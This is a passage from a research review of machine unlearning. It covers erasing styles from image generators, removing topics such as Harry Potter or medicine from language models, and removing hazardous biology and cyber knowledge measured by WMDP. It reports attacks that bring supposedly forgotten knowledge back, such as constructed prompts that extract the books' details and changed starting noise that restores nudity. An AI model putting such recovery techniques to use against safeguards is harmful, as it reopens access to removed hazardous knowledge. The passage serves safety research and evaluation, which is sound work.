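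| UCE | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Double Projections | 11.7 | 0.5 |

Retention looks nearly perfect, but the other four artists are mostly poor tests of it because their styles differ so much from the erased artist's. Keeping Warhol while erasing Rembrandt is easier than keeping Cassatt while erasing Degas. The closest pair is probably Caravaggio and Rembrandt, who both used strong contrasts of light and dark. The unedited model scored only 63 percent on Van Gogh, the lowest of the five, perhaps because some of his labels describe his usual subjects so well.

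A multimodal model can also act as the judge. Amara and colleagues used a system called Gecko, in which Gemini 1.5 turns a prompt into questions, looks at the picture and answers them. The score is the share of questions with the right answer. On prompts containing an erased concept, MACE reduced the score from 84 to 38 percent. A picture can earn marks for the requested background, so 38 percent isn't the share of pictures that still showed the target. On prompts for related concepts that the model should have kept, the score fell from 78 to 68 percent. This approach lets researchers see which questions a picture failed, although a question such as "Is this in the style of Van Gogh?" would still leave the judge to decide what counts as that style.

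Any of these scores can also depend on the random noise from which a picture starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reran prompts that had produced no nudity after erasure, changing only the starting noise. Nudity came back in up to 55 percent of the new pictures, depending on the method. The SELECT test of artists used five samples of starting noise for each prompt, which may be too few to rule out the same problem for an individual style.

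### Which targets have sharper boundaries

SELECT's results don't suggest that image generators encode styles much more diffusely than objects, a difference that could make styles harder to define. SELECT tested about 100 of each by copying one cross-attention layer at a time from a model with the concept erased into the original model and measuring how much the concept weakened. On average, the effect was spread as widely as if about 10.5 of the 16 layers contributed equally for styles, and about 10.1 for objects.

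Styles and objects differed more in how reliably the researchers could weaken them. Across seven types of anchor, the target's response fell by less than a set threshold in 35 percent of cases for styles and 11 percent for objects. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, because CLIP can't detect the loss of a style it doesn't recognise.

On this evidence, objects have sharper boundaries than artistic styles, mainly because people agree about most of them. Disputes over kittens and felines affect the scores, but people agree that a red bird is a bird and that a wine glass is not a cup. These boundaries are clear enough to check current methods against, and the methods often fail to follow them.

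The same is true of a style only when someone has decided beforehand which images count as that style, as UnlearnCanvas does with software. For a real artist, a method could remove only the name, only the brushwork or only close copies of known paintings, and each result would match one reasonable reading of the request. The greater damage to similar artists in EraseBench fits this view, but it could also arise because the artists on the benchmark's list are unusually similar to the erased one.

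## Topics in language models

Harry Potter looks easier to remove than Van Gogh's style, because the books are full of names and invented words that rarely occur elsewhere. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the books. They trained it further on passages in which generic wording replaced whatever was specific to the books. They then had GPT-4 score how much knowledge of the Harry Potter world the model showed when it continued passages about it. This Familiarity score was 77 percent lower than the original model's.

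In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the same model in other ways. The model did about as well as the original on trivia questions about the books, and better when it had to write short answers. A high Familiarity score requires terms specific to Harry Potter, which the training had taught the model to avoid, so the measure favoured the method. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le later added specially constructed text to prompts to extract details of the books from models that had appeared to forget them.

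The edit also reduced the model's knowledge of English mythology and of the making of the Harry Potter films. Lynch and colleagues count both losses as side effects. English mythology is clearly outside the target, but someone who asked for Harry Potter to be removed could easily have wanted knowledge of the films removed too.

### A thousand neighbours for each topic

Lynch and colleagues chose a few related subjects by hand. RippleBench, by Rinberg and colleagues, measures damage over a range of distances from the target. It starts from 1,273 questions related to biological weapons, which reduce to 584 seed topics. For each seed topic, a search program ranks the 1,000 most similar articles in English Wikipedia. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracts facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions. The finished benchmark has 352,961 different questions.

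The result for each unlearning method is a curve instead of a single score:

ripple effect at distance x = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over all topics at distance x from a seed topic

Distance can be measured by an article's rank in the search results or by the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the two articles. For the seed topic "Influenza B virus", the ranks are roughly as follows.

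| Rank | Examples | Rinberg and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 | core |
| 10–50 | avian influenza, viral pneumonia | near or dual-use |
| 50–100 | rhinovirus, enterovirus | adjacent |
| 100–250 | virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus | same sub-domain |
| 250–500 | herd immunity, DNA sequencing | general biomedical context |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB (database software), lists of films | unrelated |

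These ranks measure how similar topics are, not whether they belong to the same concept. Influenza A is a different virus from influenza B, so perfectly removing only influenza B would leave much of the "core" row intact. Removing all influenza would require removing that row and part of the next one, which also contains pneumonia.

The researchers asked paid online workers which of two articles was closer to a given topic. When one article ranked in the top ten and the other much lower, 85 to 97 percent of answers matched the ranking. When both ranked low, answers matched it no more often than chance. The ranking is therefore reliable for large differences in closeness but not for small ones.

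### How accuracy changes with distance

Rinberg and colleagues used the benchmark on Llama3-8B-Instruct and eight edited versions of it. Two of the methods, ELM and representation misdirection (RMU), have appeared in earlier comparisons. The other six were:

- gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set
- RMU with added adversarial training
- representation noising, which makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise
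- representation rerouting, which sends those activations in unrelated directions
- TAR, which trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge
- PB&J, which projects out the target's directions while protecting others

The unedited model's accuracy was high at every distance from the seed topics. All eight methods lowered accuracy most on articles close to those topics, and with nearly all of them it recovered as the articles became less similar. The recovery was smooth with ELM. TAR and gradient difference caused steep losses that persisted for distant articles, while representation rerouting and PB&J left accuracy on distant articles close to the original. Earlier tests of the same edited models used a general knowledge exam and reported little harm.

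The amount of training matters as well. RMU's accuracy fell steadily over eight checkpoints, while ELM's dropped sharply and then partly recovered. Two developers who stopped the same method at different times could therefore get quite different side effects.

A smooth average curve doesn't show that the damage around any single topic is smooth. Suppose a method lowers accuracy by 30 points up to a cutoff rank and has no effect beyond it, and the cutoff is 10 for one topic, 50 for another and 400 for a third. The average loss is then 30 points up to rank 10, 20 points up to rank 50, 10 points up to rank 400 and zero after that. With hundreds of topics, the steps would become small enough to look like a slope. Rinberg and colleagues give a reason to expect the cutoff to vary by topic. Material at rank 400 can still be closely related to influenza, while material at rank 50 is already becoming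 less related to the Hadza people of Tanzania.

The benchmark blurs the curve further because an article can be close to one seed topic and far from another, and its questions count at both distances. The average question appears nearly eight times. *Bacillus anthracis*, for example, is both a seed topic and the third-nearest article to the 2001 anthrax attacks. If it is also a distant neighbour of some other seed topic, any damage to it will appear in the curve as damage far from the target. All the seed topics were unlearning targets at the same time, so the curve probably overstates how far damage spreads from each one.

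### The nearest neighbours

The second main finding is that the edited models did much worse on the original 1,273 questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest articles. Rinberg and colleagues call this difference at the very start of the curve the "bomb-next-door" gap.

The gap and the gradual fade can both occur in the same model. Suppose accuracy falls by 40 points on the original questions, 15 on the nearest articles and 5 on distant ones. The loss shrinks sharply from 40 to 15 right beside the target, then gradually to 5. The fade means the removal was too wide, because it reached past the topic's edge, and the gap means it was also too narrow, because it left much of the topic in place. A developer who tested only the original questions and a general exam would see a large loss on the first and a small one on the second, as they would after a successful removal.

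Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings rather than concepts, and that an evaluator could mistake the loss of the exact items used in training for the loss of the topic. This can't be the whole explanation for ELM, because it trains on passages about the subject and not on the test questions. ELM also makes the model write more like a novice than an expert, so we would expect it to affect specialist questions more than encyclopaedia facts, even about the same bacterium. The gap is leakage if the request was to remove all knowledge of anthrax, but part of it is correct behaviour if the request covered only specialist knowledge.

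The size of the gap is also uncertain. It is visibly smaller when plotted against cosine similarity instead of rank. Some of the nearest articles are about something else that shares the target's name, like the album *Agent Orange*, and forgetting the target doesn't require forgetting those.

The format of the questions could contribute too. In RippleBench, the correct answer is C for 44.1 percent of questions and B for 37.6 percent. A model that had forgotten everything and always answered C would score 44 percent, compared with 25 percent on a test with evenly distributed answers. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons of a model before and after unlearning, because both versions see the same questions. That is reasonable for comparing RippleBench questions at different distances, but less convincing for the gap, which compares two sets of questions where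 guessing may produce different scores. The researchers could check this by shuffling the order of the answer options and rerunning the test.

Testing the same facts in both styles would be more informative. If a model fails an original question but correctly answers an encyclopaedia-style question about the same fact, it has lost the ability to answer one phrasing. If it fails both but still correctly answers questions about other facts concerning the bacterium, it has lost part of the topic.

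### Biology with and without medicine

Filtering the training data lets a developer choose a topic's boundary before training. Shilov and colleagues tried two boundaries for biology when training 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, which contain 3.7 percent of the text. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both models trained for the same number of steps, with more text on the remaining subjects replacing what was removed.

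Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted each model's loss into an equivalent amount of computation. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted the curve loss = α × C^(−β), where C is the computation used. For each filtered model, they found the value of C at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss. The compute penalty is the percentage by which this value falls short of the computation used in the full training run. A penalty of 95 percent means the model is only as good as an unfiltered one trained with 5 percent of the computation, and a negative penalty means it is better than the unfiltered model.

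| Compute penalty, percent | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The stricter filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one, and it kept the model from learning most of what it would have learned about neighbouring subjects. When the researchers later trained the models on biology again, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million. By these measures, the weak filter is clearly the better choice.

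However, the researchers used the same labels to choose what to remove and what to test. Wikipedia's topic classifier scores each article for many topics, and they kept only the highest-scoring one. An article on insulin could therefore count as medicine even if it was almost as much about biology. The weak filter would leave it in the training data, and the biology test would exclude such articles. A model could learn a good deal about human cells from medical articles without much effect on its biology score. Someone who considers human physiology part of biology would want a different test, and might find a larger advantage for the strict filter.

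Selective gradient masking confines a topic to parameters that the developer later deletes. It removes more biology than either filter, and it keeps more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the other one. A filter has to keep or discard each article as a whole, but with masking the model can learn the chemistry in an article while much of the biology ends up in the parameters to be deleted.

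Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with "military and warfare" as the target and found similar trends. This time the neighbouring subjects were history, biography and transportation. When each article gets only one topic, an article about a general has to count as either warfare or biography, and one about a warship as either warfare or transportation.

### Where medicine ends

In January 2026, Rathi and Radford also separated medicine from biology, but they removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They defined "medical" mostly by the subjects in three medical tests. The table below pairs most of the subjects they included with closely related ones they excluded.

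| Medical | Not medical |
|---|---|
| symptoms, diagnoses and treatments | wellness and meditation |
| medical devices and procedures | cosmetic surgery |
| neurology | psychiatry, mental illness and psychology |
| virology, immunology, pathology and disease | public health and epidemiology |
| medical genetics | non-medical genetics and biochemistry |
| human physiology | pregnancy and childcare |
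| the medical and pharmaceutical industries | healthcare policy and education |

This definition is unusually explicit, but it leaves borderline cases. A passage on how an antidepressant works is about both pharmaceuticals, which the definition includes, and mental illness, which it excludes. Most doctors would consider psychiatry and pregnancy medical, but the definition leaves out both. The list makes sense for setting up an experiment, but someone who had asked for medicine to be removed would find it strange.

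A definition in words also has to become a label for every token in the training data. Rathi and Radford did this in four steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B. Claude models described the features and selected those that concerned medicine. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average strength.
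3. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one of the features was active on it. The researchers repeated this until no more tokens qualified, so that "insert the catheter" would count as a whole phrase and not just "catheter".
4. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier, which could label the whole training collection cheaply.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on unseen web text, measured against the labels from the first three steps. This score doesn't measure how well the classifier agrees with people. The researchers set the thresholds in those steps mostly by looking at examples and describe the labels as noisy.

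About 77 percent of the documents had at least one token labeled medical. A separate classifier for whole documents marked 18 percent of them as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document therefore removes a lot of text on other subjects and leaves medical sentences in the documents it keeps.

### What the filtered models knew

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of their token filter let a model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them. A stricter version replaced those tokens with a placeholder and reduced training efficiency on medicine 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

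The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly reduced accuracy on biology questions but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. As in RippleBench, the unintended harm was concentrated in subjects close to the one being removed, although token filtering did not involve editing a trained model.

The filtered models' answers to health questions show what knowledge remained. When the researchers asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the models wrote about temperature, and one described a cold as a lack of heat. They had kept the temperature meaning of "cold" but lost the illness. Asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, another model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. These subjects come from the psychology part of the definition, which the filter had left in place.

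The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a category. A linear predictor could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well using a filtered model's activations as using an unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But the models trained with token filtering were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Recognising the broad category helped when the researchers taught the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learned to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, the category's boundaries come from the filter, and a different definition of medicine would change them.

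The method seems to tolerate rough labelling, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as the one trained on token labels. Random errors were more harmful, and even a small increase in them made filtering considerably less effective. Neither test covers disagreement about where the concept's boundary lies. Someone who counts psychiatry as medicine would make no more mistakes than Rathi and Radford, but that person's filter would consistently remove different text and produce a model with different gaps.

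The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, while their aim was to remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine. A chemistry passage might improve a model's medical answers without mentioning medicine. Defining the concept by the tokens' influence on the model would therefore select different tokens than defining it by subject matter, and probably nobody could describe that selection as a list of subjects.

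### Facts in two places at once

A fact can appear both in a document that a model should forget and in one that it should keep. For example, a newspaper might ask a developer to remove its report of an earthquake that an encyclopaedia also describes. *DUSK* (2026), a benchmark, tests this situation with sets of documents that describe the same subject in different styles. Some facts appear in every set and others in only one. When a developer removes one set, the model should lose the facts found only there and keep the shared ones.

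This test has no borderline cases, because the model should forget a fact if every document containing it is in the forget set and keep it otherwise. Even so, most of the nine unlearning methods tested could suppress the wording of the unwanted documents but had trouble removing the knowledge found only in those documents without also damaging the shared facts.

This rule suits a request to forget a document, but not a request to forget a topic. A model retrained without the newspaper's report would still learn about the earthquake from the encyclopaedia, so it is correct to keep the facts the two share. Keeping those facts is a failure if the request is to forget the earthquake itself.

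Results from benchmarks of this kind may not apply to facts from a model's original training, because the models learn the test facts through extra training shortly before unlearning. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) compared the two cases using 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Extra training on the facts before unlearning made forgetting smoother and preserved 10 to 50 percent more of the model's other knowledge. Without that extra training, unlearning was unstable, and the model tended either to relearn the facts or to lose much of its other knowledge. Removing a real topic is therefore likely to be harder than removing an artificial one.

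### Crude methods or unclear topics

None of these results proves that topics have unclear boundaries. A method that changes too much of a model will damage neighbouring knowledge even if the topic's boundaries are clear, as seems to have happened in DUSK. RippleBench also supports this objection, because its eight methods started from the same model and had the same targets, yet their curves differed greatly. If the fade reflected the topic's boundary, the curves should have been more alike.

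Rinberg and colleagues also ran ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and RMU on Zephyr-7B. Each method's ripple curve was nearly identical across the models. How far the damage spreads therefore seems to depend mainly on the method, which is good evidence against using a ripple curve to decide what the topic includes.

Even a perfect method would cause some loss on related subjects, since biology articles, for example, also teach some medicine. The weak filter in Shilov and colleagues' experiment left biology articles out of the training data rather than editing a trained model. The model still had a compute penalty of 7 percent on medicine, chemistry and earth science, even though more text on other subjects filled the gap. The researchers expect that a filter without labelling errors would have increased this penalty, because it would also have caught the biology in other articles.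 RippleBench compares each edited model with the original, so its curves combine this unavoidable loss with any further loss the method causes.

How much related knowledge a model loses also depends on which fact is being removed. *The Silence of the Facts* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on 11,600 questions about rare and popular facts. Larger models had more difficulty forgetting popular entities and often lost related knowledge, while rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects. This is probably because models connect popular facts to more of their other knowledge. Crude methods can't fully explain the difference, since the methods were the same for both groups. Unclear boundaries can't explain it either, because a fact about a famous person can be just as definite as one about an obscure person.

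A gradual loss of accuracy can therefore have at least three causes: a crude method, knowledge that the topic shares with its neighbours, and disagreement about which facts belong to the topic. To separate them, researchers would need a model trained from scratch without the topic, and independent judgements by specialists about whether each question belongs to it. Ideally, the specialists would judge the questions again after a month, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants did with everyday categories. RippleBench has neither the model nor the judgements. Its online workers did match questions to topics, but they weren't specialists, and they picked the likeliest of four topics instead of judging whether a question fell inside one.

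The causes would then leave different traces:

| Cause | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| Crude method | On questions that every specialist places outside the topic, the edited model does worse than the retrained one. Better methods reduce the difference. |
| Shared knowledge | The retrained model also does worse than the original on those questions. Better unlearning methods can't remove this loss without giving the model more than retraining would. |
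| Unclear topic | Specialists disagree about some questions, so they also disagree about which text to leave out when retraining. Better methods don't settle the disagreement. |

Retraining a model the size of Llama 3 for each specialist would be far too expensive, but models like Shilov and colleagues' are small enough that one could realistically retrain once for each specialist's version of biology and compare the results. If the models differed only on a few disputed questions, the objection would be largely right, and developers could concentrate on better methods. But if a disagreement about physiology changed what the models knew about much of medicine, developers would still have to choose a specialist, however good their methods became.

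## Dangerous skills and dual-use knowledge

Specialists could agree on which facts count as biology and still disagree about which of those facts make a model dangerous. A topic is a body of facts, while a skill is the ability to combine facts, often from several topics, to achieve something. For example, how a vaccine trains the immune system is a fact within biology, but designing a vaccine is a skill that also draws on chemistry, statistics and laboratory practice. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes knowledge, which is often localised, from capabilities, which emerge when many pieces of knowledge interact.

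Whether a fact counts as part of a dangerous skill can depend on how people use it, unlike the case of a mule, which is hard to classify because of what it is. A fact about anthrax toxin is easy to classify by topic, but whether it belongs to the target depends on whether someone uses it to make a weapon or a vaccine. Researchers call such knowledge dual-use.

### Green, yellow and red

Much of the research on removing dangerous skills from language models uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. The version of the paper published at ICML, a machine learning conference, has 3,668 questions, including the 1,273 on biology that RippleBench started from. Question counts and results below come from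 the 4,157-question version unless another paper is named.

The benchmark sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard.

| Level | Biology | Computer security | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | general biology | general computer security | keep it |
| Yellow | expert-level virology, reverse genetics | reverse engineering, precursors to finding vulnerabilities | test for it and remove it |
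| Red | biological weapons | attacks on critical infrastructure | put it out of reach by removing yellow |

A public test can't include red knowledge without helping attackers, so every question is yellow. Li and colleagues chose questions that stand in for the red level in three ways:

- Precursors: research that makes known pathogens more dangerous comes before the development of new ones, so a model that lacks the first should also lack much of the second.
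- Neighbours: some questions within a chemistry topic are far more sensitive than others, so the writers asked questions close to the sensitive ones.
- Components: a cyberweapon has several parts, so a model that knows nothing about the parts should be less able to help build the whole. Some parts have ordinary uses, and the writers favoured those that are mainly offensive.

Unlike the neighbours in tests on image generators, WMDP's neighbours are knowledge that the developer removes on purpose, because it is close to something more dangerous that would be too risky to show anyone.

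The yellow level therefore depends on a judgement about benefits and harms. For example, 345 of the biology questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that gene therapy relies on these vectors, but they expect that giving the general public this information would do little good and could cause harm. A gene therapist might well draw the line elsewhere. The researchers also measured what models knew about chemistry, but did not try to remove that knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

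Li and colleagues also checked whether removing yellow knowledge affects knowledge closer to red. After unlearning, accuracy also fell on a private set of 122 especially hazardous biology questions. This is good evidence that the yellow questions are a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge, but the check doesn't test a skill. They note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to create a weapon.

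### What left with the yellow knowledge

The same paper introduced representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on the forget set. The table shows the percent accuracy of two language models before and after applying CUT, an earlier version of the method. Random guessing would give 25 percent.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
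|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All general-knowledge subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary virology fell to about the level of guessing, and Yi-34B lost 38 points on ordinary computer security, though the two WMDP rows and the last row look like a successful removal. Li and colleagues count both drops as failures because the models lost introductory knowledge that belongs to the green level. The method removed both the green and the yellow knowledge in virology.

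Part of the reason is that nobody gave the method examples of where yellow ends. The researchers had collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but general Wikipedia text worked better, because text too similar to the forget set taught the model the unwanted knowledge again. The problem also occurs with harmless subjects. When they used the method to remove international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent, although removing physics barely affected accuracy on mathematics.

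### Questions that the documents don't answer

A forget set for a skill can also be too narrow. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that lowers the probability of the least predictable tokens in the forget set, since those tend to carry its specific information. The method worked well on four other benchmarks but reduced accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions by only about 3 to 5 points. They reported in May 2026 that this may be because most of those questions rely on knowledge the supplied documents don't contain.

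To check, they searched the forget set for every word of at least seven characters in each correct answer, excluding common words. They used the shorter version of WMDP. At least one word appeared for 92.9 percent of the 1,273 biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the 1,987 computer security questions. They then read five of the computer security matches and found four coincidences. In one, "address" referred to computer memory in the question and to network hardware in the document.

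Hu and colleagues estimate that the documents teach the answers to roughly 10 to 15 percent of the computer security questions, but one fifth of 46.1 percent is about 9 percent. Five matches are also too few for a reliable figure. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from below 1 percent to about 33 percent of the questions, and they may not be representative because they were the first five matches. The search can also undercount, because it misses answers made up of short words and documents that explain the same idea in different words. The general finding is still plausible for computer security but less certain for biology, where the researchers did not inspect any matches and the forget set includes papers that the question writers had used.

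One of the five questions asks what a short program will output. A reader can work out the answer by following the program step by step, so no document needs to contain it. The question tests a skill, and deleting text about computer attacks would not necessarily affect that skill.

According to Hu and colleagues, WMDP rests on the assumption that models learned the tested knowledge from the supplied documents. However, Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalise from a limited sample to a whole field of hazardous knowledge, and on that view, questions the documents don't answer are part of the test. If the target is what the documents teach, a drop of 3 to 5 points may be about right for Zephyr-7B. RMU's drop from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on the same model is closer if the target is the ability to attack computers, though some of it may come from general damage to the model's understanding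 of computing.

Some of the questions may not belong to the target at all. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), raters read 128 of WMDP's computer security questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that forgot only the dangerous material should keep its original accuracy on those 20. For Gemma 2 9B, which started at 58 percent, the ideal score is therefore:

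(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

If the model originally answered all 20 correctly, the ideal score rises to about 37 percent. The first calculation gives an ideal score of about 28 percent for Zephyr-7B. The model scored 24.9 percent after CUT, so it may have lost harmless knowledge too. By these raters' judgement, a score at the level of guessing is too low, although it is usually treated as perfect forgetting.

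Getting specialists to mark the boundary between hazardous and safe knowledge is difficult in practice. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) introduced WMDP++, which adds safe questions that resemble the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 for computer security and 100 for biology. A human expert checked the computer security questions, but checking the biology ones would have taken too much time from highly specialised experts. The paper relies partly on GPT-5.2's safeguards to prevent hazardous questions. In biology, "safe" therefore partly means whatever those safeguards allow, and a developer who uses the questions to protect harmless knowledge adopts that definition.

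### Rebuilding a skill from its parts

Suppose a developer had a perfect list of dangerous knowledge and removed everything on it. A general argument suggests that the skill could still come back:

1. Dangerous skills consist of parts that also have beneficial uses.
2. A capable model that keeps the parts can recombine them.
3. Removing the skill therefore means removing the parts, along with their beneficial uses.

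A model can work out the harmless fact that mules are almost always infertile if it knows that mules have 63 chromosomes and that animals whose chromosomes don't pair up properly are usually infertile. If a developer removes the number 63, the model can still calculate it, because horses have 64 chromosomes, donkeys have 62, and a foal gets half from each parent. To keep the model from reaching the conclusion, the developer would have to remove facts about horses or donkeys, or some basic genetics.

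Barez and colleagues expect models to reconstruct removed abilities in chemistry and computer security from harmless knowledge. They conclude that unlearning is much better suited to removing specific data than to controlling capabilities. Their paper reviews open problems and includes no experiment in which a model rebuilds a dangerous skill, so the argument depends on its premises.

The first premise is most convincing for computer security. Someone who writes secure code needs to understand the flaws that attackers use, and Li and colleagues agree that most knowledge in the field serves both attack and defence. They are more optimistic about biology, where they think a developer could remove knowledge of historical weapons programmes without much effect on work on countermeasures.

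Even when a harmful fact and a useful one share some of a model's internal representations, others may be specific to the harmful fact. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that earlier methods failed because they changed representations that harmful and benign abilities share. CIR leaves the shared representations alone and changes only those specific to the unwanted facts. On the WMDP benchmark, it disrupted the model 30 times less than earlier methods, and its effects were over 30 times harder to reverse. But CIR removed individual facts, and the paper estimates that full safety in biology and computer security would require removing orders of magnitude more of them. It also notes that existing forget sets for these fields contain mostly benign text.

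Another recent method, REX, still lost neighbouring knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) introduces it for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. REX moves hazardous knowledge into chosen experts and then deletes those experts. In the biology test on Gemma 4, accuracy on subjects close to the target was 59.8 percent after REX and 60.4 percent after RMU, with a similar amount of hazardous knowledge removed. The two results aren't independent, because REX also uses a light round of RMU to clean up after deleting the experts, so their similarity is only weak evidence that the loss comes from the knowledge itself rather than from a crude method.

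### Bottlenecks

The premises of the recombination argument don't fully support its conclusion. A developer only has to remove enough parts of a skill to block every route to it. If a model could build the skill from parts A and B, from A and C, or from A, D and E, removing A would block all three routes, and the model would lose only A's beneficial uses. The argument succeeds only if every way of blocking all the routes would sacrifice substantial beneficial uses.

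A part like A is a bottleneck. The best candidates are facts that a model can't derive, such as the results of difficult experiments. Similarly, a model that knows all of genetics still can't work out the name of a particular mule. Removing knowledge of historical weapons programmes may sacrifice few beneficial uses, but it achieves little if a model can reach the same skill without that knowledge.

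Filtering experiments support the idea that some knowledge is hard to rebuild. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to complete the answer without seeing options, while the filtering had only minor effects on general ability. Roland and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models of different sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between them on removed topics widened with size, while the gap on other topics stayed small. If larger models were better at reconstructing what the filter had removed, the gap on removed topics should have narrowed.

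These results count against a simple version of the second premise, in which a model automatically fills in whatever is missing. They are weaker evidence about the leading models, which are far larger and can reason through many steps before answering. Multiple-choice questions and tests of how well a model predicts text give it little opportunity to reason this way.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more direct test, intended to measure scientific discovery. Researchers would remove a known result and the knowledge that leads straight to it, then ask the model to derive the result again in a setting that allows step-by-step work, such as a program that checks proofs. Success would count only if none of the removed material had leaked back. Researchers could use this test to measure how well a model recombines its remaining knowledge on a harmless theorem before they study the same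 ability with weapons knowledge. But a failure could mean either that the model can't recombine knowledge or that the unlearning damaged its reasoning.

That damage can be severe. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), RMU considerably reduced the accuracy of reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science tests, and another method, NPO, reduced it to zero. Both methods were meant to remove knowledge, so the lost reasoning was a side effect. They also left sensitive information in the models' written reasoning. If a developer deliberately disabled a model's ability to draw inferences in order to prevent recombination, the model would be of little use.

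A narrower option is to block the inference only when it leads to the dangerous conclusion. The model would have to reason normally about chromosomes except when the subject is mules. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and this exception complicates the rule, so training might produce a block that is easy to get around or that damages other reasoning. This prediction is reasonable but needs testing.

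For removal to be effective, the bottleneck knowledge must also be hard to find outside the model. Li and colleagues write that some of the biology questions cover knowledge a low-skilled person could readily find online. A user can paste such information into the prompt, and a model that still has the other parts can use it. Removal is therefore most useful for scarce knowledge, which is also less likely to have been in the training data.

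### Different knowledge for different users

Another reply is that removing a skill does sacrifice beneficial uses, but not everyone has to lose them. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. Roland and colleagues' removable modules reduce the training this requires. One modular model covering five combinations of permitted topics needed a fifth as much training as five separate filtered models.

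*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that leaves the model's knowledge in place. Experts divide sensitive material into categories and decide what users must prove to access each one. A classifier checks which categories an output belongs to. By default, the system refuses anything in the grey zone.

Someone still has to draw the boundaries of these categories, but mistakes do less harm. If the classifier wrongly treats a fact about vaccines as weapons research, a vaccine researcher has to go through verification but can still get the fact. Students and hobbyists without an institution to vouch for them may still lose access. Verification also has to establish a user's intentions, which are harder to check than identity.

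Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them. Someone who asks the ordinary version to write a login page, without mentioning security, could therefore get less secure code.

### One concept, two uses

If a concept has both good and bad uses, a developer could try to remove only the bad ones. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests this with 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 concepts. The most common concepts are cybersecurity, with 302 pairs, and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), with 219.

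The harmful examples come from an existing collection of unsafe answers by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 assigned each one a concept and then wrote a benign question and answer about the same concept. The researchers trained models on both halves, applied an unlearning method to the harmful half and asked new questions of both kinds. A language model judged the answers, giving a separation score:

separation = average helpfulness on benign questions − average harmfulness on harmful questions

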